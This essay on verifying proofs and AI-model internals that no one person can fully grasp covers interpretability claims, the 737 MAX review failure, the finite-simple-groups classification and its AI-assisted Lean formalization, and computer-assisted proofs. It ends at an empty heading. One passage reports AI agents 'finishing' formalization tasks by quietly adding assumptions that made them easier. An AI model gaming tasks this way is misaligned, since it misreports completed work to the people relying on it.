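# Verifying AI internals that no single person can fully understand

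## What does it mean to check something no one person understands?

Some mathematical proofs are too long for any one person to check. Mathematicians rely on the results anyway, either because experts have divided up the proof and checked the parts, or because a computer has checked every step. Researchers who study large AI models have a similar problem, because a large model consists of billions of numbers and nobody can read through them and say what they do. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute, and its claims about those parts need checking too. Collective interpretability would mean many people and machines explaining one model together and checking each other's work. Mathematicians have decades of experience with shared checking, some of it bad, so their practices are a natural place to look for methods.

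### Theorems, proofs and formal proofs

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that derives the theorem from earlier theorems or from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. The theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number has a short proof. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b), and this is even because a + b is a whole number.

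Even this argument leaves gaps. It uses the rule that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b) without naming it, and it assumes that the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number. Human readers fill such gaps without noticing. A formal proof has no such gaps. It is written in a precise language so that a computer can check every step against fixed logical rules. According to *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (Carette, Farmer and colleagues, 2019), this requires a formal language, in which a program can tell whether an expression is well formed, and a set of rules that turn expressions into other expressions. A proof is then a series of rule applications that begins with axioms and ends in the theorem. A program can always determine in finite time whether a given text is such a proof, but for most formal systems no program can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof at all.

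Formalization means turning ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. People do this in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Much of a proof assistant exists to help the user, and mistakes there do little harm as long as one small part, the kernel, has to accept every step. The kernel must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

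We still have to trust some things even when the kernel is sound. If someone had typed in the wrong definition of "even", the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a check to mean what it seems to mean, including the axioms, the kernel, the definitions and the hardware.

In modular review, people check a large proof in parts. Each part goes to reviewers competent in it, and agreed statements connect the parts. A blueprint is a human-readable plan of a formal proof that lists the lemmas (intermediate results), how they depend on each other, and which are done.

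### Claims about the inside of a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Developers obtain them by training, which automatically adjusts them over a very large amount of text to improve the predictions. After training, the weights stay the same for every text. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text, so they differ from one text to the next. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single computing unit inside one of the model's layers, whose output is one activation.

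A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, across one or more neurons, that researchers take to stand for a concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a one-neuron example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 pushes the model's output towards the word "John", both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description covers only when the neuron becomes active, and does not mention John.

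A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that a researcher claims carries out one task. In the Gospel case, to use an invented example, a researcher might claim that neurons in early layers become active at the words "fourth Gospel", their outputs drive neuron 2760, that neuron adds "John", and later layers turn this into the answer. The researcher can test this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity to see whether a claimed cause has the claimed effect. If the claim is right, switching off the early neurons should silence neuron 2760 and spoil the answer.

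If the answer stays the same, the circuit is at best part of the explanation. That will happen often, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts along several paths. An explanation that covers only one path can therefore sound right and still leave out most of what the model does. Such an explanation lacks what researchers call faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

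### Four questions

Someone who says that a proof, or an explanation of a model, "has passed its checks" may have any of four questions in mind:

- Is the claim true?
- Does it say what we need to know?
- Do the separately checked parts fit together?
- Does anyone understand the whole?

One person can answer all four questions about the theorem on even numbers in a single reading. For anything large, different people answer them using different methods, and their answers can conflict.

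The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version as a modification of an older airliner. The rule for modified aircraft required an assessment of only the changed areas and whatever the changes affected. One change was MCAS, a software function that pushes the nose down in certain flight conditions. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported the link to MCAS in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the approval process.

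In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule for modified aircraft, which worked for single changes but worked badly for the cumulative effect of many changes and for interactions between systems. Among other complaints, the panel said that some available safety rules had been applied only in part during the approval. Still, a claim that a change complied with a rule could be true while the aircraft was dangerous.

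Passengers need to know whether an aircraft is safe, and compliance with regulations is a proxy for that. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety, because complex systems can interact in ways the regulations do not cover. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a similar weakness in the FAA's guidance, which made inadequate assumptions about how pilots respond to flight-control failures.

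The parts did not fit together either. According to Shepardson and Freed, the panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing had designed the software for high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds, and the panel asked whether poor communication explained why nobody dealt with the consequences. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal quoted the panel's finding that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise.

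An aircraft can be safe enough to fly in even if no one person fully understands it. The same approval process had helped to produce a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. JATR members recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. Someone would then be responsible for how the parts fit together, which requires much less than understanding everything.

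### The one-brain barrier and borrowed evidence

Carette and colleagues coined the term "one-brain barrier" for the limit that mathematics meets when a result requires more knowledge than a single human brain can hold. They roughly estimated, without offering any measurement, that research in a field would probably end if a mathematician needed more than 25 years of work before contributing new ideas to it. They also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might have stayed open because it lay beyond the barrier. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis that fills 17 million lines of Lean (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The new ideas in the proof have not yet been explained.

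Carette and colleagues use a lesson from software engineering to explain why working in groups may help mathematicians only a little. Adding people to a project can slow it down, because they have to spend time communicating, and the usual remedy is to have some people who understand the whole project in detail. On this view, a small group meets much the same barrier as one person, a little later. Carette and colleagues name two ways around it: discoveries that make a whole area of mathematics easier to learn, and large-scale computer support.

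Large AI models may well lie beyond the barrier too. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and present safety work needed interpretability sooner.

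A person may need to learn much less to be entitled to believe a result than to contribute to one. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considered a person A who has evidence for a statement p, and a person B who has none but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig argued that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B could never follow A's evidence. But B's reason is odd, because it is not itself evidence for p. Hearing about A does not strengthen the case for p, and a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence.

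Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that last step and counts B's good reason to trust A as evidence. Hardwig had foreseen this objection and thought it made little difference. Whether or not B's reasons count as evidence, they depend on A's, and if A turns out to have no evidence, B's belief has no support either.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper of 1983 with 99 authors, which reported on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, in order to isolate 47 that counted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig reduced the pattern to a chain of five people:

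- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true then o is true.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Hardwig rejected the view that nobody knows p, because it would mean that most cooperative science never yields knowledge. So either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the five of them know it as a community although no member does. Hardwig found the second option easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

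This chain, like any divided check, can fail where one person relies on another's result. D combines n with o, so C and D must mean exactly the same thing by o. If the statement C established differs slightly from the one D used, the conclusion can fail even though all five worked carefully. Hardwig observed that bias and bad faith matter less among equals, who can test an argument for themselves, and more to a layperson, who has to take it on trust. They are therefore harder to catch in a chain of specialists, where almost everyone is a layperson about almost every link.

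Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* distinguishes kinds of knowledge that a reader gains together from a short proof. A person can know that a theorem is correct, perhaps because a reliable colleague vouches for it. A person can know the proof, which means understanding its shape and key steps and being able to carry out most of them. And a person can know the theorem from having worked through the proof correctly. Many mathematicians have the first kind of knowledge of the classification of finite simple groups, though no individual has read the whole proof.

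### Deduction and measurement

Unlike a mathematical theorem, which follows from axioms, an interpretability claim about a trained model is mostly empirical, and nobody designed the model in detail.

The proof about even numbers covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and no later example can overturn it. Claims about neurons, by contrast, come with error rates. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to a second model acting as a judge. From a description alone, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but the figure comes from the neurons and passages tested, and different text could give a different figure. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier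 work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

Developers choose a model's general structure and its training text, but training sets the weights. Elhage and colleagues, quoted by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, noted in 2021 that developers and users keep discovering capabilities in a model years after its training. They compared interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. This comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because a compiled program, unlike a trained model, usually began as readable source code.

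Researchers disagree about which parts of a model to describe. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such examples persuaded much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers must untangle them with a second trained model before studying anything. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence and that the neurons themselves are the right units, but calls this a working hypothesis. Someone proving a theorem about even numbers doesn't have to wonder whether "even number" is the right unit of study, but in interpretability an experiment could overturn the choice of units.

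The claims are mostly, but not entirely, empirical. A model's weights are exact numbers and its output follows from them by arithmetic, so some statements about the model can be proved mathematically. Testing every possible input would prove many of them, but this usually requires an infeasible amount of computation. A compact proof establishes a bound on a model's behaviour and takes much less computation to check.

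## How did group theorists come to trust a 15,000-page proof?

Mathematicians have relied on the classification of finite simple groups for more than forty years, although nobody has read its whole proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. For most of that time, mathematicians trusted it because experts had reviewed its parts. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released a formal proof of the entire theorem. Axiom's staff and AI agents had to work through the old arguments in detail to produce it, so we can now compare what experts believed about the original proof with what the papers contained.

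### A complete list of simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one and then another gives a member of the collection, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. A subgroup is a group inside another group. It is normal if, for every n in the subgroup and every g in the whole group, gng⁻¹ is also in the subgroup. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the one that contains only the identity, the transformation that changes nothing.

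Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The rotations of the cube break down into three groups of two elements and one group of three, and these sizes multiply to 24. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, the pieces are the same however one breaks the group down. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is one of the following:

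- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group on at least five symbols, which consists of the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce
- a group of Lie type, from one of 16 infinite families that mathematicians construct over finite number systems
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

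Group theorists had to find the finite simple groups and also prove that there are no others. Ronald Solomon, who has worked on the proof for most of his career, told Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, that a new element would not embarrass chemists because they never try to prove that they have found them all. Group theorists say they can prove that their list is complete, so a new finite simple group would embarrass them.

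### Dividing the proof

The proof begins with a minimal counterexample, as Testa (2026) explained in lectures at Tsinghua University. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be a missing group with as few elements as possible. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so every smaller subgroup of G is built from known simple groups. The task is to show that G must also be on the list.

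G cannot be cyclic of prime order, because those groups are on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that any group with an odd number of elements breaks down entirely into cyclic groups of prime order. G does not break down this way, so it has an even number of elements. Every such group contains an involution, which is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice.

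The centralizer of t is the subgroup of elements that commute with t, meaning that applying them before or after t gives the same result. If the centralizer were all of G, t and the identity would form a normal subgroup of two elements, which G cannot have because it is simple. So the centralizer is smaller than G, and its pieces are known.

The algebraist Richard Brauer had recommended studying simple groups through these centralizers in 1954. With K. A. Fowler, he proved that only finitely many simple groups can have an involution with a given centralizer. Mathematicians could then treat each possible centralizer as a separate problem, assuming that G has an involution with that centralizer and working out what G can be. Sometimes the answer was a previously unknown group. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* recounts that Zvonimir Janko started from a centralizer made of a two-element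 group and the alternating group on five symbols. In 1965 this led him to a new sporadic group with 175,560 elements.

At a meeting in Chicago in June 1972, Daniel Gorenstein presented a 16-step programme for finishing the proof. He sorted the possible forms of G into layers of cases and explained which cases existing papers covered, which were wide open, and where to expect difficulties. Contributors told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had looked good but completely unrealistic. By 1976 some of them thought the work was nearly over.

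Because the proof was divided into cases, young mathematicians could work on one case without mastering the rest. Gorenstein handed out tasks and kept track of progress, but no central office collected and checked results. Remmert and Waldecker are still looking for documents that show exactly how Gorenstein and others shared out the work.

### Checking without a referee for the whole

No one could referee the complete proof, and even single papers were hard to check. In 1970 Jon Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein published a paper of about 260 pages. Paul Fong, who reviewed it for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes papers after publication, admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter, and later told an interviewer that the referee had been unable to follow it either. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take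 these examples from the historian Alma Steingart, who concluded that personal trust and reputation had become part of how the community judged a proof.

Group theorists had other ways of catching mistakes. They kept returning to the same groups. In 1982 Gorenstein argued that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different perspectives, that every significant configuration had come up many times and nobody could have overlooked one. They also explained their work to each other in person. Thompson lectured on an early stage of the odd-order proof at the Oberwolfach institute in Germany in 1960, long before it appeared in print. Many of the central figures spent 1960–61 together in Chicago. At conferences in Durham in 1978 and Santa Cruz in 1979, the experts seem to have come to agree that the proof was nearly complete.

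These checks worked best for insiders, who had access to unpublished papers and new techniques. Mathematicians outside the network struggled to contribute. Remmert and Waldecker found many relevant publications from the Soviet Union but hardly any sign that authors on the two sides of the Iron Curtain used each other's work.

Everyone involved knew that the papers contained mistakes. The experts considered these "local errors", which someone who knew the methods could repair without affecting the result. Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts thought the proof essentially correct and expected no error to lead to new simple groups. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this property fixability, meaning that experts in the community could easily correct every error without substantial new mathematics. This standard is weaker than the usual one, under which an argument with an error is not yet a proof.

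Thompson was less confident that the community would notice a missing group. A colleague asked him whether he would ever find a missing group if St Peter told him that the classification had missed one and kept him out of heaven until he found it. Thompson said, "Absolutely not. No chance."

### The quasithin case

Accounts of the classification usually say Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, but Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point to a preface published in 1982, in which he dated the completion to February 1981. The announcement was premature because the proof was still missing a major case.

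Part of Gorenstein's division into cases depends on a number e(G). For each subgroup P of G whose size is a power of two greater than one, the elements g of G for which gPg⁻¹ = P form a subgroup. Then e(G) is the largest number of independent, commuting elements of order p in any of these subgroups, for any odd prime p. The case e(G) = 2 is the quasithin case. Someone had covered part of it in unpublished work, and the community had accepted a faulty sketch in place of a proof.

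Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a second omitted case, which Koichiro Harada and Solomon later repaired. Neither case produced a new simple group. Still, experts had reached a consensus while an argument of more than a thousand pages was missing, and it is hard to call a gap that large a local error.

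### Writing the proof again

By the early 1980s Gorenstein had begun a second-generation proof with Richard Lyons, and Solomon soon joined them. They wanted to remove local errors, improve old papers with later ideas, show how the parts connected, and put the proof in roughly one place. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that without a coherent account the proof might gradually disappear into "the dusty pages of forgotten journals".

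Trusting the proof required more than the published papers. Aschbacher pointed out that it relied on "well-known" theorems that nobody had written down. Much of the knowledge of how to use the techniques and repair faulty arguments existed only in the heads of people who had worked on the proof. Steingart described the danger as "uninvention", meaning that a community can lose the ability to prove something it once proved. Gorenstein died in 1992. In 2015 Smith said that the remaining experts were getting old and wanted to write the ideas down before they died, retired or forgot.

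The rewriting has taken longer than the original burst of work in the 1970s. In 1994 the authors expected it to fill 3,000 to 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon expected about ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The new volumes also contain mistakes, which the authors collect in a public errata list. In the list, last updated in March 2022, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name for finding errors, including Thompson. Elsewhere in mathematics, according to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, someone who finds an error usually just writes to the author.

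### Can a community know a proof that no member knows?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell consider what Hardwig's idea that a community can hold knowledge could mean for the classification. Outsiders can rely on the group theorists for the theorem, just as most people rely on the physicists at CERN for the existence of the Higgs boson. Knowing the proof is harder, since Gorenstein did not know all of it and probably nobody else knew more of it than he did.

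Their solution depends on what we mean by saying that a group knows something. We could mean that every member knows it, which is false here. We could mean that the group is an organised agent with its own beliefs, but group theorists are too loosely connected for that. Or we could mean that the members know it between them. "NASA knows how to make a space shuttle" can be true because a programmer knows how to write the software, a chemist knows how to make the fuel, and so on, until together they know everything needed to make one.

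For group theorists to know the proof of the classification as a community, each contributor has to understand their own part well enough to teach it, and some people have to know how the parts fit together. If both conditions held when Aschbacher and Smith finished in 2004, the community knew the proof that year, although no single member did.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell also ask whether group theorists can know that no serious error remains. They use the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea that we can sometimes learn from silence. For example, we can conclude that no war has broken out because we would have heard about it by now. This works only if reliable people are looking, have had time to find out, and would tell us. On this basis, group theorists around 1980 may have had good reason to believe that the proof was sound, but they could not have known it, because the quasithin case was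 missing. Their successors are better placed, provided that people kept reading the long papers and reported what they found.

The argument is open to several objections. Some contributors, including Gorenstein, were dead by 2004, so there may have been parts no living person understood. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell reply that we could count the dead as members of the community. That preserves the claim about knowledge, but dead members cannot repair errors, and the community's ability to repair errors was the reason for tolerating them. They also concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between local errors and serious ones, and that a sceptic could see the term "local error" as a way of playing errors down.

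Someone can also understand an argument thoroughly and teach it well even though it contains a false step. The parts then do not add up to a proof, no matter how well the members know them. In 2026 it became possible to look for such steps systematically.

### Twenty-four days in October 2026

In November 2024, a participant in a Lean community discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) thought it "hopeless" to ask humans to formalize such a long proof, but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. In August 2026, Nie and colleagues published a formalization of major parts of the classification, with more than 994,000 lines of Lean produced with AI agents in about seven months. Much of the difficulty was in making the parts fit together. Authors had written independently and at different times, so two papers might define the same object differently or use one name for different objects. Even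 if each paper was translated faithfully, the translations could then be incompatible.

Axiom built on this work and on Lean's general library. The company began on 1 October with a blueprint of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. According to a Chinese technology outlet's report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), some agents broke theorems into smaller tasks while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed them. Human mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles. Early on, agents often "finished" a task by adding an assumption that made it easier, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

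The project by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean after 24 days. Their project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books among the sources. The formal proof follows the first-generation proof, so it checks the argument that experts had trusted as well as the theorem. The kernel accepted every step, but people still have to judge whether the formal definitions express the intended mathematics. Guu (2026) stresses this point in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, about a project that reused Axiom's code.

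虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents recorded hundreds of anomalies in the published papers. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing assumptions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages of the original proof. The true number of errors may be higher, because agents that found a different way to prove a statement didn't need to follow the published argument to the end.

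One of the 34 was in the work by Aschbacher and Smith that had closed the quasithin gap, in a lemma equating two quantities. The agents found a counterexample in SL₂(5), the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 over the number system with five elements, where one quantity was 1 but had to be 2 for the equation to hold. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But a later argument depended on the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

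### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which group theorists use to show that nothing is missing from the list. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as unbalanced if it contains an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) does not lie inside O(G). If G is simple and has an even number of elements, O(G) contains only the identity, so G is unbalanced if some O(C) contains anything else. The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, which allows group theorists to identify a whole group from certain features of its centralizers.

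Axiom had chosen to follow a proof that Walter published in 1986. Walter assumed that applying a certain operation to a group in a particular family of simple groups would give simple groups in the same family. The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49).

PSL₂(49) consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 over the number system with 49 elements, with each matrix and its negative treated as the same. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group. Doing it twice raises every entry to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this number system, so the symmetry is an involution. The elements it leaves fixed include a copy of PSL₂(7), the corresponding group over the number system with seven elements. Walter's family excluded PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of two. The operation therefore produced a group outside the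 family, which left a gap in the proof.

The second-generation proof offered another route, but using it would have meant formalizing a large amount of new material, so Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory Solomon developed in 1976 suggested a way around the false step, and the agents proved and formalized a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". It states conditions under which the relevant simple pieces survive when one compares certain subgroups. Together with known results, it gave the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used first-generation methods and did not need the new result, 机器之心 reported.

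Walter's mistake looked less like a local error in October than it did once the shorter route was known. The October repair took a new theorem and the advice of two veterans of the original proof, which is more than the easy correction that experts had promised. The shorter route suggests that the community had the necessary tools all along. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell could defend their view by saying that group theorists knew how to prove the theorem, even if one published proof was wrong. But this is a weaker claim than that they knew the proof, since nobody had put the tools together in that way or could have identified the false step as a place where they were needed.

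### How far the result supports expert review

As Feit and other experts had predicted, Axiom found errors in the papers but none that changed the list. Gorenstein's claim that nobody could have overlooked a significant configuration was too strong, since the proof had omitted cases, but he was right that no groups were missing.

The audit also shows that this kind of review can miss a faulty proof of a true theorem. Mathematicians who use a false theorem may notice the problem, because sooner or later it conflicts with something else. If only the proof is wrong, there is no such conflict. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, so people could apply it for forty years without meeting a contradiction, and only someone who worked through Walter's argument closely could have discovered the mistake. Walter was notorious among group theorists for local errors, which was a useful warning, but this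 error still remained in the published record.

We can't infer much from one audited success about how often divided expert review succeeds. The classification had unusual advantages: more than a hundred specialists, a shared programme, decades of attention and a well-funded effort to rewrite it. Mathematicians had also searched for simple groups for over a century, which gave them reasons besides the proof to believe the list. Other respected work has turned out to be wrong. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, discovered around 1999–2000 that a key lemma in his earlier work was false and could not be saved as stated. In 2013 he confirmed that one of his results from 1989 was also false, as 虎嗅网 recounts, although another mathematician had proposed a counterexample in 1998. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to formalize a representative sample of long proofs that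 experts had accepted, and report both the failures and the successes.

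## What happens when expert review cannot settle a proof?

Experts on finite simple groups agreed that the classification theorem was true while part of its proof was still missing. Reviewers of other proofs have failed to reach a verdict or have reached opposite ones. The proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture depend on more computer calculation than a person could repeat, and mathematicians eventually wrote formal proofs of both. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has been harder to settle because Mochizuki and his critics disagree about what one of its steps means.

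### The four-colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) reports that their proof needed about 1,200 hours on an IBM mainframe.

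Appel and Haken began with a minimal counterexample, as the group theorists did. Theirs was a map that needs five colours and has as few countries as possible. They listed nearly 1,500 configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries, and showed that every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, which means that if a map contains it, one can build a smaller map and turn a four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. Because the counterexample is minimal, the smaller map must have a four-colouring, so the counterexample would have one too, which is a contradiction.

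A computer did the reducibility checks by working through the possible colourings around each configuration. Appel and Haken did the other part of the proof mostly by hand, and it filled hundreds of pages that few people wanted to read. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of this part for a master's thesis in 1981 and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

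In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could check it from beginning to end. Tymoczko accepted the theorem but argued that we believe it partly because we trust a machine and its program. Experiments give the same kind of evidence, so he concluded that calling the result a theorem changes the meaning of "proof". He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a brilliant colleague called Simon says he has verified, until "Simon says" becomes a legitimate step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of step, although we have better reasons to trust the computer.

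Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps us check whether something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that people who check a long calculation by hand also rely on empirical evidence, such as their own record of calculating correctly. This seems right, since anyone who read the 255-page odd-order proof had to trust their memory and notes. But someone still has to check whether the program is correct, and one programming mistake can affect thousands of cases.

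In 1989 Clement Lam used about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer to rule out a finite projective plane of order 10, a system of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line contains 11 points and any two lines meet exactly once. Lam called the outcome "only an experimental result" and asked for an independent check. Hales noted in 2013 that nobody had provided one. In 2021 Curtis Bright and colleagues published a new search, using different software that produced certificates for other programs to check.

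In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a second proof of the four-colour theorem, having tried to read the original and given up. Their proof needed only 633 configurations, and a computer could also check the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, but readers still had to trust the programs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which covers both the mathematics and the correctness of the calculations. This proof is no easier to survey than the earlier ones, but readers now have to trust Coq's kernel, which people use for many other proofs, instead of programs written for this theorem alone.

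### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler believed that the densest way to pack equal spheres is the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. László Fejes Tóth proposed a strategy for proving this in the 1950s and later suggested using computers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof with 300 pages of mathematics and about 40,000 lines of code. They reduced the question about infinitely many spheres to a finite number of arrangements around a single sphere, then used about 2,000 hours of computer calculations to show that none of these could lead to a denser packing.

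The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees, who studied Hales's proof for four years, found no step they believed to be wrong, and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, thought that mathematicians would have to get used to this uncertainty, as experimental scientists had. A referee can check whether an experiment's results are consistent, but cannot certify that the experimenters did everything correctly.

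The *Annals* published the proof in 2005 and stopped trying to check computer code in the papers it receives. Hales wanted more certainty, and in 2003 he had started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. He rewrote the whole argument as a book-length blueprint, and the team finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the work took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The team also had to repeat the calculations inside the proof assistants, which is much slower than running ordinary programs. One group of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, whereas Hales had by then cut the running time of the ordinary programs to about 20 hours.

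Flyspeck finished checking Hales's proof, a task that had exhausted the referees. The referees and Hales agreed on what each step claimed, so the remaining work was long and tedious but well defined. AI has since made such work far less laborious. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, about a week after finishing the one in 8 dimensions. It came to about 500,000 lines, which the company later cut to about 200,000.

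### Errors in Voevodsky's accepted work

The Kepler referees admitted they had stopped checking. But readers can skip the hard parts of a paper without telling anyone, so the author and everyone else may believe somebody has checked it. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky described how his false lemma and his false theorem of 1989 were accepted for so long.

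The lemma was in a 1993 paper that became part of the basis of motivic cohomology, a theory that applies methods from topology to algebraic equations. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it years later while lecturing on the paper in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

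Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov announced a theorem about representing shapes by algebraic structures. Carlos Simpson later published a counterexample but could not say which step of their proof had failed, so the mistake could have been in either paper. Voevodsky and Kapranov, who both had strong reputations, were sure it was in Simpson's. Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody pushed to settle the dispute. Voevodsky did not accept that Simpson was right until fifteen years later, when he was already using a proof assistant for his own work.

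Mahboubi (2016), in *Machine-checked mathematics*, cites Voevodsky's experience to show how much a community asks of its reviewers. They have to be competent in every area a proof uses, concentrate well enough to detect every flaw, and ignore the author's reputation and their own relationship with the author. For some proofs, such people are very hard to find.

### The abc conjecture

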